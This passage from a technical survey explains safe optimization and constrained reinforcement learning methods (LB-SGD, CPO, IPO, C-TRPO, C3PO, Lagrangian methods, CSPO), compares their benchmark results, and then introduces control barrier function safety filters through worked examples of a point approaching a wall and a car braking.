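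Since l cannot exceed L, the most favorable case is l = L. Then c is about 0.04 for one constraint, 0.001 for two, and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for five. With η = 0.01 and five constraints, the guaranteed distance is 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is useless as a safety margin because no thermometer could distinguish it from zero. The guarantee is still useful in the proof, where it shows that step sizes and measurement counts stay finite. But because of the fourth power, going from one constraint to five multiplies the worst-case number of measurements per step by more than 10²⁸.

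The point the algorithm converges to has a much larger guaranteed margin from the constraints than the iterates leading to it. For convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues show that every slack at the barrier solution is at least ηβ/(2mLR), which shrinks only in proportion to 1/m.

### The price of safety

The table gives the number of measurements LB-SGD needs to reach accuracy ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For convex problems, ε is the gap to the best objective value. For nonconvex problems, it measures how far the point is from satisfying the conditions for a constrained optimum, which may be only local.

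| Problem | Steps | Measurements per step | Total | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁷ | 128 times |
| Convex | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |
| Strongly convex (curved at least a fixed amount in every direction) | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁵ | 32 times |

Many real systems return only values, not gradients. For these systems, LB-SGD estimates each gradient by comparing the value at x with values at random points on a small sphere around x. Those points are trials too, so the halving rule also limits the sphere's radius. With d variables, the totals grow by a factor of d².

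For comparison, efficient methods for convex problems with known constraints need about ε⁻³ measurements when they get only function values. Staying safe under unknown constraints therefore multiplies the number of measurements by another ε⁻³, or a thousand at ε = 0.1. Usmanova and colleagues know of no proof that every safe method needs this many, so some of the extra measurements may be due to the algorithm rather than the problem.

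### Tests against safe Bayesian optimization

The main rivals are safe Bayesian optimization methods, which fit a statistical model to the measurements and try only points that the model rates as safe. SafeOpt does this over the whole space, and LineBO along one line at a time. Usmanova and colleagues ran three synthetic tests, each with its optimum on the boundary, and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the running times at the largest size of each test:

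| Test | Variables | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic objective in a box | 4 | 0.8 s | 41 s | 213 s |
| Rosenbrock function (a standard nonconvex benchmark), two quadratic constraints | 4 | 0.3 s | 13 s | 63 s |
| Bell-shaped well, one quadratic constraint | 20 | 2.7 s | 1,038 s | not run |

In the box test with four variables, LB-SGD also needed noticeably fewer measurements than SafeOpt or LineBO. On the Rosenbrock function, it beat SafeOpt and roughly matched LineBO. In the third test, LineBO tended to get stuck near the boundary, where few lines offer a safe improvement. When Usmanova and colleagues enlarged the region so that the optimum lay inside it, LineBO performed well again. SafeOpt searches for the global optimum, while LB-SGD finds only a local one, and running times do not reflect this advantage of SafeOpt.

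In the box test, LB-SGD used one or two measurements per step, with a noise level of 0.001. The convergence proof requires far more measurements, so the method can work in conditions the theory doesn't cover.

### A robot that switches to a harder task

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and collecting rewards. A constrained Markov decision process has costs as well as rewards, and it sets a limit on the policy's expected total cost. The slack is the limit minus the expected total cost, and the program can estimate it by averaging the total cost over several runs of the policy.

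Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot with a camera must reach a goal without touching obstacles. The policy had about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe starting point, they trained each robot on an easier version with a larger goal area, then shrank the goal area. They used three robots, with five random seeds each, to compare LB-SGD with the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a penalty with a running estimate of the multiplier.

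After the switch, LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit on all three robots. With the augmented Lagrangian, costs quickly rose above the limit because the method had to relearn its multiplier estimate, which suited the old task. A barrier has no multiplier estimate to relearn, since its push of η/s depends on the current slack. But LB-SGD explored less and ended with slightly lower rewards.

The guarantee does not cover this experiment, because the theory requires errors that average out to zero. The algorithm estimated rewards and costs from a neural network's model of the environment, and the errors in those estimates may not average out. The evidence for safety here is the observed cost on three robots.

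### Gradient estimates from whole trajectories

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, supply some of the missing theory. Their version of LB-SGD estimates values and gradients without a model, using trajectories recorded by running the current policy in the real environment. They prove that it needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories and that, with high probability, every policy along the way is feasible. If policies stay random enough to keep exploring, the final policy is close to the best one overall, even though the problem is nonconvex, apart from an error that depends on how flexible the class of policies is. A rival method needs only ε⁻⁴ trajectories, but it guarantees only that the constraint holds on average over training, so some policies can violate it if others satisfy it with enough margin.

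They also give an example in which no direction leads away from all nearby constraints. The goal is to minimize y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0, whose boundaries meet in a cusp at the origin. At the barrier solution, the smaller slack is 162η³. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces this slack from 0.16 to 0.00016, so by the fourth-power rule the measurements per step increase by a factor of 10¹². When such a direction isn't guaranteed to exist, their bound on trajectories per step grows as exp(4/η), which is about 10¹⁷ at η = 0.1.

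The experiment uses a grid of 36 cells with a rewarded cell and two penalized areas, one for each constraint. One time in ten, a move goes in a random direction other than the one chosen, so even a careful policy sometimes enters a penalized area. With η = 0.01 and 3,000 trajectories per step, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit after 4,000 steps. The guaranteed minimum distance from the paper's version of the distance lemma is at most 0.00005 in this setting, so the actual slack was at least 400 times larger. But the run used 12 million trajectories on a very small problem.

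Another barrier method, which used a fixed step size, learned faster and came closer to the best reward. But Ni and Kamgarpour had to tune the step size by hand, because larger steps violated the constraints. On a real machine, this tuning could cause accidents.

They also report that all the algorithms they tested, including LB-SGD, can occasionally take a bad step and produce an infeasible policy. Sometimes the next update makes the policy feasible again. When it doesn't, they return to an earlier policy, collect more trajectories and take a smaller step. This lets training continue, but on a real system the violation would already have happened.

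### Newer methods, with and without a barrier

*Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) applies the logarithmic barrier to extremum seeking, in which a controller tunes a running system from live measurements. In one simulation, the controller had to minimize θ² while keeping θ below −1. With the logarithmic barrier, θ settled near −1 without crossing it. An earlier method, based on a control barrier function (a rule that limits how fast the system may approach a constraint), reached the constrained optimum but crossed the limit slightly on the way.

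Another approach is to relax the barrier so that it stays finite at and beyond the boundary. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization based on Adaptive Relaxed Barrier Functions* (2025) does this and states that its iterates can be infeasible as a result.

*Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025) removes the barrier, so its method does not divide by the slack s(x). The method minimizes f(x) − λ·s(x) for a fixed λ, then lowers λ a little and repeats. In a convex problem with one constraint, any λ above the true multiplier gives a feasible minimizer, so the method starts with a large λ and approaches the true value from above. Each reduction in λ is proportional to the current slack, and x may move only within a safe ball computed from the slack and the steepness bound.

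For example, suppose we minimize ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The minimizer for a given λ is x = 2 − λ, so the slack is λ − 1 and the true multiplier is 1. Each round, the rule lowers λ by an eighth of the slack, so the slack shrinks by an eighth. A slack of 0.5 falls below 0.01 after 30 rounds.

The slack measurement has to be accurate only to within a fixed fraction of the slack, so when the slack halves, the number of measurements needed grows by a factor of four, compared with sixteen for the barrier. The total number of measurements falls to ε⁻² for strongly convex problems, ε⁻⁴ for convex ones and ε⁻⁶ for nonconvex ones. At least for a single constraint, then, a large part of the extra measurement LB-SGD requires is due to the barrier and not to the safety requirement. To handle several constraints, Usmanova and Levy merge them into a smoothed version of the worst one, which multiplies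 the total by another factor of 1/ε. The method still needs fewer measurements than LB-SGD on convex problems, but on nonconvex ones it needs ε⁻⁷, the same as LB-SGD.

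## Training a policy under a cost limit

Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm needed 12 million trajectories on a tiny grid. Researchers training simulated robots often allow about 10 million single time steps for a whole run, and their policies are neural networks with thousands of parameters. Their algorithms need far less data but have weaker guarantees. Each algorithm estimates how an update will change the cost, and the estimate can be wrong.

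### The cost limit and the cost advantage

In the constrained Markov decision processes of the previous section, every step from one state to the next brings a reward and a cost. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The expected total cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

With a cost limit of d, the slack is d − J_C(π). The goal of training is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

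With γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of 100. Some papers multiply this total by 1 − γ to get an average cost per step, which is 1 here. Benchmarks usually report the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, often with a limit of 25.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that averaging treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. Under a limit of 25, for example, a policy is feasible whether it incurs a cost of 25 in every episode or a cost of 250 in every tenth episode and none in the others.

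To predict how an update will change J_C, the algorithms use the cost advantage:

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

V_C(s) is the expected future cost from state s under the current policy. Q_C(s, a) is the expected future cost if the policy takes action a first and then continues as usual. If a robot's expected future cost is 3 and cutting a corner would raise it to 5, then cutting the corner has a cost advantage of 2. (For costs, a positive advantage is bad.)

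The difference in total cost between a new policy π′ and the current policy π is exactly

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ)

where the average is over the states and actions that π′ would encounter. Those states are unknown until somebody runs π′. The algorithms therefore average over the states that π has already visited, and adjust only for the new action probabilities. This is accurate to first order when the two policies are close.

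### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the method of that name, CPO. Each update solves this problem:

maximize E[A_R(s, a)] subject to J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π′, π) ≤ δ

A_R is the reward advantage, the counterpart of A_C. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies that satisfy the last condition make up the trust region, and δ is its size. If actions follow a normal distribution, δ = 0.01 lets the mean action shift by about 0.14 standard deviations in a typical state.

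For a neural network, CPO solves an approximate version. Let Δθ be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, and H the curvature of the divergence:

maximize g·Δθ subject to b·Δθ ≤ slack and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

A line search then shortens the step if the new policy fails the original conditions on the collected data.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y. Its reward is x + y, its cost is x, the cost limit is 1, and H is the identity matrix. The policy is at (0.9, 0), and δ = 0.02 allows a step of length up to 0.2. Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which would raise the cost to 1.041. CPO instead takes the step (0.100, 0.173), which brings the cost exactly to 1.

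If the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step:

Δθ = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b

This moves the policy from x = 1.3 to x = 1.1. A step of 0.2 can reach the limit from there, so the ordinary update works again.

The guarantee for the exact update is a bound on the violation:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·A_max/(1 − γ)²

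A_max is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of 1,400·A_max in total discounted cost, or about 14·A_max in normalized average cost per step. If the cost of a step is never more than 1, the average can't exceed 1, so the bound adds information only when A_max is below about 0.07. Shrinking δ by a factor of 100 would reduce the bound only by a factor of 10.

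*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accurately describes CPO as bounding the size of the worst violation. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) overstates the guarantee by saying that CPO ensures constraint satisfaction once the policy is feasible.

Achiam and colleagues did derive an update with that stronger property. It adds the largest possible prediction error to the predicted cost, which for γ = 0.99 is about 14,000·A_max times the square root of the divergence. If the slack is 5 and A_max is 0.1, then even when the predicted cost doesn't rise, the divergence can be at most 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than 0.01. Updates that small would make training extremely slow, so CPO uses the ordinary trust region and accepts possible violations.

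Achiam and colleagues also add a term to the cost in most of their experiments, to leave room for error. The term is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, simulated robots earn reward by running in a circle or gathering apples, and incur costs by leaving a safe area or touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly on it in the two simplest tasks. The added term compensated for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors.

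They also tried fixed penalties and had the same difficulty choosing the coefficient as in the first section's toy problem. On one task, a coefficient of 1 led to enormous costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

### IPO: a barrier in the objective

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), by Liu and colleagues, adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method for training without constraints. PPO has no explicit trust region. It removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely in a single update, typically by more than 20%. IPO maximizes

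L_PPO + η Σᵢ log(dᵢ − J_Cᵢ(π))

This needs only ordinary gradients, whereas CPO has to work with the curvature matrix H.

IPO has the familiar guarantee that the gap to the best value is at most m·η for m constraints. The proof assumes that a point where the gradient is zero is a minimum, which holds for convex problems but not in general for neural networks. The bound also applies to PPO's approximate objective instead of the actual reward, and it does not cover violations during training. LB-SGD lets a step use at most half the slack, but IPO has no similar rule, so an update can go past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

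A fixed η also leaves a bias, because IPO settles at a cost η/λ below the limit, the same slack as on the central path. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, the barrier's gradient in x cancels the reward's at x = 0.9. IPO then increases only y, and x stays at 0.9 however long training lasts.

The size of this bias is hard to predict because the multiplier is unknown. Suppose the limit is 25 and η is 0.05. If allowing one more unit of cost would raise the reward by 0.1, the remaining slack is 0.5, but if it would raise the reward by only 0.01, the slack is 5, a fifth of the limit.

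Liu and colleagues found that a smaller η gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. They suggest finding a good value by binary search, which requires a separate training run for each value tried. Lowering η during training, as in the classical barrier method, would remove the bias, but it also weakens the push that keeps the policy away from the limit.

In the IPO paper's experiments on three simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each, IPO reached higher reward and lower cost than CPO. CPO converged faster but stopped improving once it met the cost limit.

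### C-TRPO: a barrier in the trust region

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, put the barrier into the measure of distance between policies. Their method, C-TRPO, builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method that CPO extends. With a logarithmic barrier, the update is

maximize E[A_R(s, a)] subject to average KL(π′, π) + β·[−log(1 − u) − u] ≤ δ

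where u is the fraction of the current slack that the predicted rise in cost would use. The term in brackets is about 0.001 for u = 0.05 and 0.19 for u = 0.5, and it goes to infinity as u approaches 1. The trust region therefore contains only policies whose predicted cost is below the limit.

The objective is still the reward alone. If a strictly feasible policy can be improved, the trust region around it still contains a better policy, so the barrier shortens the steps without changing the best solution. IPO instead adds its barrier to the objective, which changes the best solution.

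The barrier also changes the direction of the step, because it adds (β/slack²)·bbᵀ to the curvature matrix H. In the example, the slack is 0.1, so with β = 1 the curvature in the x direction rises from 1 to 101. The step becomes (0.002, 0.199), which is almost parallel to the limit.

The share of the slack that one C-TRPO update can use depends on δ/β. With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, an update can use at most 13.5% of the slack, even if the divergence term is zero. With the same δ, the maximum is 38% for β = 0.1 and 4.4% for β = 10. As β goes to zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

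Milosevic and colleagues prove that a policy that starts feasible stays feasible and converges to the best reward, assuming infinitely small steps, exact gradients, and parameters that can represent every policy. For the actual algorithm, they prove a bound like CPO's, with a smaller δ because the barrier uses up part of the trust region. The predicted cost can still be wrong, so after a violation C-TRPO runs a recovery step that minimizes the cost until it falls below 80% of the limit.

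In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues replace −log x with x log x, which performed better. The barrier term then stays finite at the limit, where it equals the current policy's slack. Once that slack is somewhat smaller than δ/β, an update that is predicted to land exactly on the limit can fit inside the trust region. This version also depends on the units of cost, so doubling all the costs and the limit makes the barrier stronger at the same β. They recommend β = 1. On a task with a four-legged robot, values of β up to 1 did not reduce reward, but larger values did, partly because estimates of the barrier term are noisier than those of the divergence.

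### C3PO: a limit that recedes

In a later paper, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace the barrier with a linear penalty. The method, C3PO, works with PPO and needs no curvature matrix. If the current policy is feasible, C3PO maximizes

E[A_R(s, a)] − κ·max(0, predicted rise in cost − w·slack)

The penalty begins when an update would use more than a fraction w of the slack. The algorithm recomputes the slack after each update, so this temporary limit approaches the real one as the policy's cost does. With w = 0.05 and a slack of 10, an update can raise the cost by 0.5 before the penalty begins. If it does, the slack falls to 9.5, and the next update can raise the cost by 0.475.

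Setting w = 1 gives an older method, P3O, which applies the linear penalty at the real limit. C3PO also uses the P3O penalty when the current policy is over the limit, and this penalizes any violation that would remain after the update. Unlike IPO, C3PO can therefore start from an infeasible policy.

The parameter w has nearly the same role as β. For feasible policies, capping the slack used per update at 5% is equivalent to limiting C-TRPO's logarithmic barrier term to about 0.0013. This equivalence requires κ to be larger than the update problem's multiplier, as with any linear penalty, and the proof assumes a convex problem. The experiments use w = 0.05 and κ = 30.

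The table gives one update for each method in the two-parameter example, starting from (0.9, 0) with a step of length 0.2. The C-TRPO row uses the logarithmic barrier.

| Method | Change in x | Change in y | Slack left | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.141 | 0.141 | −0.041 | 0.283 |
| CPO, or P3O with large κ | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.273 |
| IPO, η = 0.1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
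| C-TRPO, β = 1 | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.098 | 0.201 |
| C3PO, w = 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.205 |

CPO gains the most reward in this step, but any error in its predicted cost can now cause a violation. If only x earned reward, C-TRPO would use just under a fifth of the remaining slack in each update, and C3PO would use a twentieth. C-TRPO would need about 11 updates to reduce the slack to a tenth of its starting value, and C3PO would need about 45. IPO would never reduce it that far.

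Milosevic and colleagues argue that approaching the boundary of the feasible set slowly can also lead to better policies. For neural networks, this boundary is curved, and a policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a poor local optimum. Their results support this only in part. On a hopping robot, C3PO reached a reward of 1,674, against 240 for PPO-Lag, which combines PPO with an adjustable multiplier. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, PPO-Lag stayed within the limit and reached 3,033, while C3PO reached 2,458. C3PO also ended over the limit on two of the eight tasks.

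### Lagrangian methods and CSPO

PPO-Lag belongs to the family of Lagrangian methods. These maximize reward minus λ times cost, and adjust λ after each round of training:

λ_new = max(0, λ + τ·(J_C(π) − d))

Lagrangian methods raise the multiplier λ while the policy is over the limit and lower it while the policy is under. They can start from any policy and need only ordinary gradients. If λ settles at a positive value, the policy must be at the limit, so these methods have no bias like IPO's.

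The drawback is that λ can rise only when the policy violates the limit. For λ to get from its starting value λ₀ to the right value λ*, the violations must add up to at least (λ* − λ₀)/τ. With λ₀ = 0.001 and τ = 0.035, typical settings for PPO-Lag, reaching λ = 1 takes violations totaling at least 28.5, for example ten over the limit for three rounds. By then the policy may have changed so much that λ overshoots, which makes the cost oscillate around the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations while the multiplier adapts.

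Starting the multiplier at a high value avoids the early violations. Achiam and colleagues tried λ₀ = 1000 on their simplest robots, and the policies stayed within the cost limit but earned much less reward. They add that a high starting value may not help for long. In one task, the robot learned to run only after about 350 iterations, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier.

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adds a faster correction that applies only after a violation. Let v be the violation and G the length of the cost gradient. To first order, the distance back to the limit is v/G. CSPO adds to λ the amount

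ξ·v/G²

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. For a violation of 4 and ξ = 0.3, the addition is 0.3 if G = 2 and 4.8 if G = 0.5. The correction is stronger where the cost changes slowly with the parameters, because the policy then has further to go. Where the cost changes quickly, a smaller correction avoids overshooting.

The correction is zero for feasible policies, so CSPO has the same solutions as the original problem. Its guarantees cover convergence and recovery, but not feasibility during training. The violation is guaranteed to decrease only when it exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to ξ. Belouadah and colleagues use ξ = 0.85 for tasks where violations tend to be sudden and large, and 0.3 where they build up gradually. They also give a rule that automatically sets ξ to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1.

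They argue that a fixed barrier needs a feasible start and gives suboptimal policies, that penalties need careful tuning, and that trust-region methods such as CPO and C-TRPO need heavy computation with the curvature matrix. Most of this is fair, though C3PO avoids the curvature matrix and needs no feasible start. Barriers have the advantage of acting before a violation happens. How much this matters depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, violations are harmless and only the final policy has to be feasible. If a real robot learns on the job, each violation may break something, so a method that reacts only after a violation is a poor choice.

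### Violations during training

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei argued that comparisons of these methods should count costs over all of training. They also introduced Safety Gym, the set of tasks from the previous section. They were surprised to find that CPO, which Achiam had developed as first author, did worse on these tasks than Lagrangian methods and often failed to keep costs within the limit.

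Newer results are kinder to CPO. For C-TRPO, Milosevic and colleagues used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They compared C-TRPO with nine other methods, training each for 10 million steps with five random seeds. They measured cost regret, which adds up the violations over all training iterations:

cost regret = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

Feasible iterations count as zero, so a method can't offset violations with slack from other iterations. The table gives the cost regret for five of the ten methods. TRPO-Lag is TRPO with an adjustable multiplier. The first four tasks reward running and put a cost on high speed. The others involve steering around unsafe areas.

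| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | IPO | P3O | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 244 | 1,324 | 1,548 | 11 | 2,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 105 | 1,142 | 2,351 | 228 | 2,547 |
| Humanoid | 186 | 117 | 580 | 0 | 1,110 |
| Hopper | 1,056 | 3,568 | 3,958 | 14 | 6,076 |
| CarButton | 6,300 | 6,067 | 6,571 | 12,134 | 10,343 |
| PointGoal | 2,460 | 2,532 | 3,496 | 1,215 | 4,095 |
| RacecarCircle | 1,466 | 2,247 | 5,927 | 1,368 | 4,890 |
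| PointPush | 2,626 | 2,701 | 2,464 | 832 | 2,828 |

C-TRPO had less regret than CPO on six tasks. The difference was large on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, but only about 3% on PointGoal and PointPush. The recovery rule explains part of the improvement, since CPO also did better with the same rule. But C-TRPO without the rule still had less regret than CPO with it, so the barrier helps too. The barrier depends on good cost estimates, and regret rose when Milosevic and colleagues added noise to these estimates on Ant.

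IPO had more regret than CPO on seven of the eight tasks, even though only IPO has a barrier in its objective. The barrier works only if the policy starts strictly below the cost limit, the estimates of its distance from the limit are accurate, and no update takes it past the limit, and IPO does not ensure any of these conditions.

P3O, a plain linear penalty, had the least regret of the five methods on six tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to P3O staying well below the limit, which reduces its reward. That explanation fits PointGoal, where P3O's reward was 5.7 and C-TRPO's was 20.9, and RacecarCircle, where the rewards were 0.9 and 30.3. It doesn't fit the four running tasks, where P3O's reward was higher on HalfCheetah and within about 2% of C-TRPO's on the other three, giving P3O the better record overall on those tasks.

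TRPO-Lag had more regret than CPO on every task. This reverses the 2019 ranking, but the tasks and implementations differ. A Lagrangian method must incur some regret to adjust its multiplier, but TRPO-Lag's totals are far above that minimum, so most of its regret must have other causes, such as oscillation, noise, or an infeasible start.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. At the end of training, CSPO was within the limit on all nine tasks. IPO exceeded it on eight, by 0.6 to 9.7, and C-TRPO exceeded it on three.

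The comparison of violations during training covers only CSPO and five Lagrangian-type methods. CSPO returned to feasibility fastest on six tasks and had the fewest violations on five. On PointGoal, its violations lasted 3.1 training epochs on average, against 7.1 for PPO-Lag. APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, recovered faster on the other three tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it took 3.2 epochs and CSPO took 8.2. CSPO still averaged between 13 and 123 violations, depending on the task. There are no matching counts for IPO, C-TRPO and P3O, so these results do not show whether quick correction leads to fewer violations than a barrier or a fixed penalty.

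## Filtering actions with a control barrier function

The cost limits in the previous section apply to a policy's average cost, so a feasible policy can still crash in some episodes. Other requirements, such as keeping a car from ever hitting a wall, must hold in every state the system visits. Engineers can enforce these with a control barrier function, which constrains each action just before the system carries it out. The actions can come from a trained policy, an ordinary controller or a human pilot.

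### Forward invariance

The state x lists the quantities that determine how the system will move, such as position and speed. The action u is what the controller chooses, such as the braking force. A designer defines the safe set with a function h(x) that is non-negative inside the set and negative outside it, so h corresponds to the slack. The safe set is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it.

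*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling anywhere on its boundary. That is, ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h over time. This condition applies only on the boundary, so it gives a controller no guidance inside the set. The first control barrier functions, from 2007, instead required ḣ ≥ 0 at every safe state, which would prevent a car from ever getting closer to the car in front.

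The modern condition lies between the two. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some permitted action satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α·h

The gain α sets how fast h may fall. The allowed rate shrinks as the state nears the boundary, where h cannot fall at all. Even at the fastest allowed rate, h decays exponentially and never reaches zero. With α = 2 per second, for example, it drops from 1 to 0.14 in one second and to 0.02 in two.

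Any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace α·h. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded safe set forward invariant, then h satisfies the condition for at least one such function, so allowing these functions keeps the condition from being too strict.

### Why the barrier no longer blows up

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents two forms of the modern condition. The reciprocal form, like the barriers used in optimization, uses a function B that goes to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h. It requires Ḃ ≤ c/B for some constant c. For B = 1/h, this becomes ḣ ≥ −c·h³, so it also limits how fast h may fall. The zeroing form is the condition ḣ ≥ −α·h, which has no term that goes to infinity.

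The zeroing form has become standard mainly because it still works outside the safe set. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the system to h = −0.1. With α = 2, the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0.2, so h must rise and the system returns towards the safe set. The reciprocal form has no meaning there, just as the logarithmic barrier cannot bring back an optimizer that has left the feasible region. Very large values of B are also awkward for the small computers that run controllers. In a cruise-control simulation, Ames and colleagues found that the zeroing form gave smoother acceleration, though they describe their experience with this as limited.

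### The filter

A safety filter based on a control barrier function takes four steps to set up and run:

1. Choose h so that every state with h ≥ 0 is acceptable.
2. Check that at each of those states, some action within the actuator limits satisfies the condition.
3. Choose α.
4. At each moment, take the proposed action u₀ and find the nearest action that satisfies the condition:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x) and the actuator limits

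In many mechanical systems, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Then ḣ is linear in u, and step 4 is a quadratic program, a convex problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraints, the filter returns it unchanged.

With a single barrier and no actuator limits, the solution is a short formula. With more constraints, a computer usually solves the program again at every step, which is not always practical. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out that an aircraft maker would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario, and that training a policy with a filter in place can require solving enormous numbers of programs. They show that the solution has an explicit formula for each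 combination of active constraints. Because ten barriers have up to 1,024 combinations, their method avoids searching through them all by keeping the current formula, checking whether it still applies, and calling the solver only when it doesn't.

### A point moving towards a wall

Let a point at position x move along a line towards a wall at x = 1, with its velocity as the action, so that ẋ = u. With h = 1 − x, the rate of change ḣ is −u, and the condition becomes

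u ≤ α(1 − x)

The speed must not exceed α times the remaining distance. Suppose α = 2 and the controller always proposes a speed of 1. The filter changes nothing until x = 0.5, where the limit is 1. At x = 0.9 it allows a speed of 0.2, and at x = 0.99 a speed of 0.02. The point keeps getting closer to the wall without touching it. If it starts at x = 1.1, the filter requires a velocity of −0.2 or less, which moves it back toward the wall.

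The slope of h must not be zero at the boundary. The function (1 − x)³ describes the same safe set, but at x = 1 both sides of the barrier condition are zero, so every action satisfies it, including actions that move the point through the wall.

This example is easy because the point can stop instantly, and standing still is always safe. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such systems passively safe and argues that many published demonstrations use them to support claims about robots in general, although a robot with inertia cannot stop instantly.

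### A car with limited brakes

Suppose a controller sets the acceleration of a car heading for a wall, but can't set its speed directly. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it, and a the strongest deceleration the brakes can provide. Using h = d as the barrier function fails because d can be positive even when a crash is unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, where no permitted action can prevent the crash.

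The function has to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

When the car is moving away from the wall, h equals d. If braking can slow the car in the example at 8 m/s², it needs about 125 meters to stop, so h is about −124 meters.

With u as the acceleration, ḣ = −v(1 + u/a). Full braking, u = −a, makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition at every safe state for any positive α. The check in step 2 therefore succeeds, and the filter's limit on the acceleration is

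u ≤ a(α·h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 25 meters. With α = 1 per second, at 45 meters from the wall the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 meters it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 meters it must brake fully.

This h is non-negative at every state from which the car can still stop in time, so no filter could safely allow any other states.

Ames and colleagues applied the same idea to lane keeping in their 2016 paper. The car had to stay within 0.9 meters of the center of its lane with a lateral acceleration of at most 0.3 g. By the stopping-distance formula, a car at the center may drift sideways at up to 2.3 m/s, and one 0.8 meters off center may move outward at no more than about 0.8 m/s. In a simulation on a curved road, the car stayed within both limits.

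They also simulated cruise control behind a slower car, with a required gap in meters of 1.8 times the speed in meters per second. Their first h was the actual gap minus the required gap, and it set no limit on braking. The car kept its distance but braked harder than the comfort limit of 0.25 g. A second h also subtracted the distance needed to slow down within that limit. With this h, the car braked earlier and satisfied both requirements.

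### When the action takes effect late

Another problem with the plain distance d is that its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration u, so the condition ḣ ≥ −α·h places no restriction on the action. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of a constraint as the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, which is two for the car's distance.

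High-order control barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition repeatedly. For the car, define a new function

h₂ = ḣ + α₁·h = α₁·d − v

and require ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂·h₂. This does contain the action, and it gives

u ≤ α₁α₂·d − (α₁ + α₂)·v

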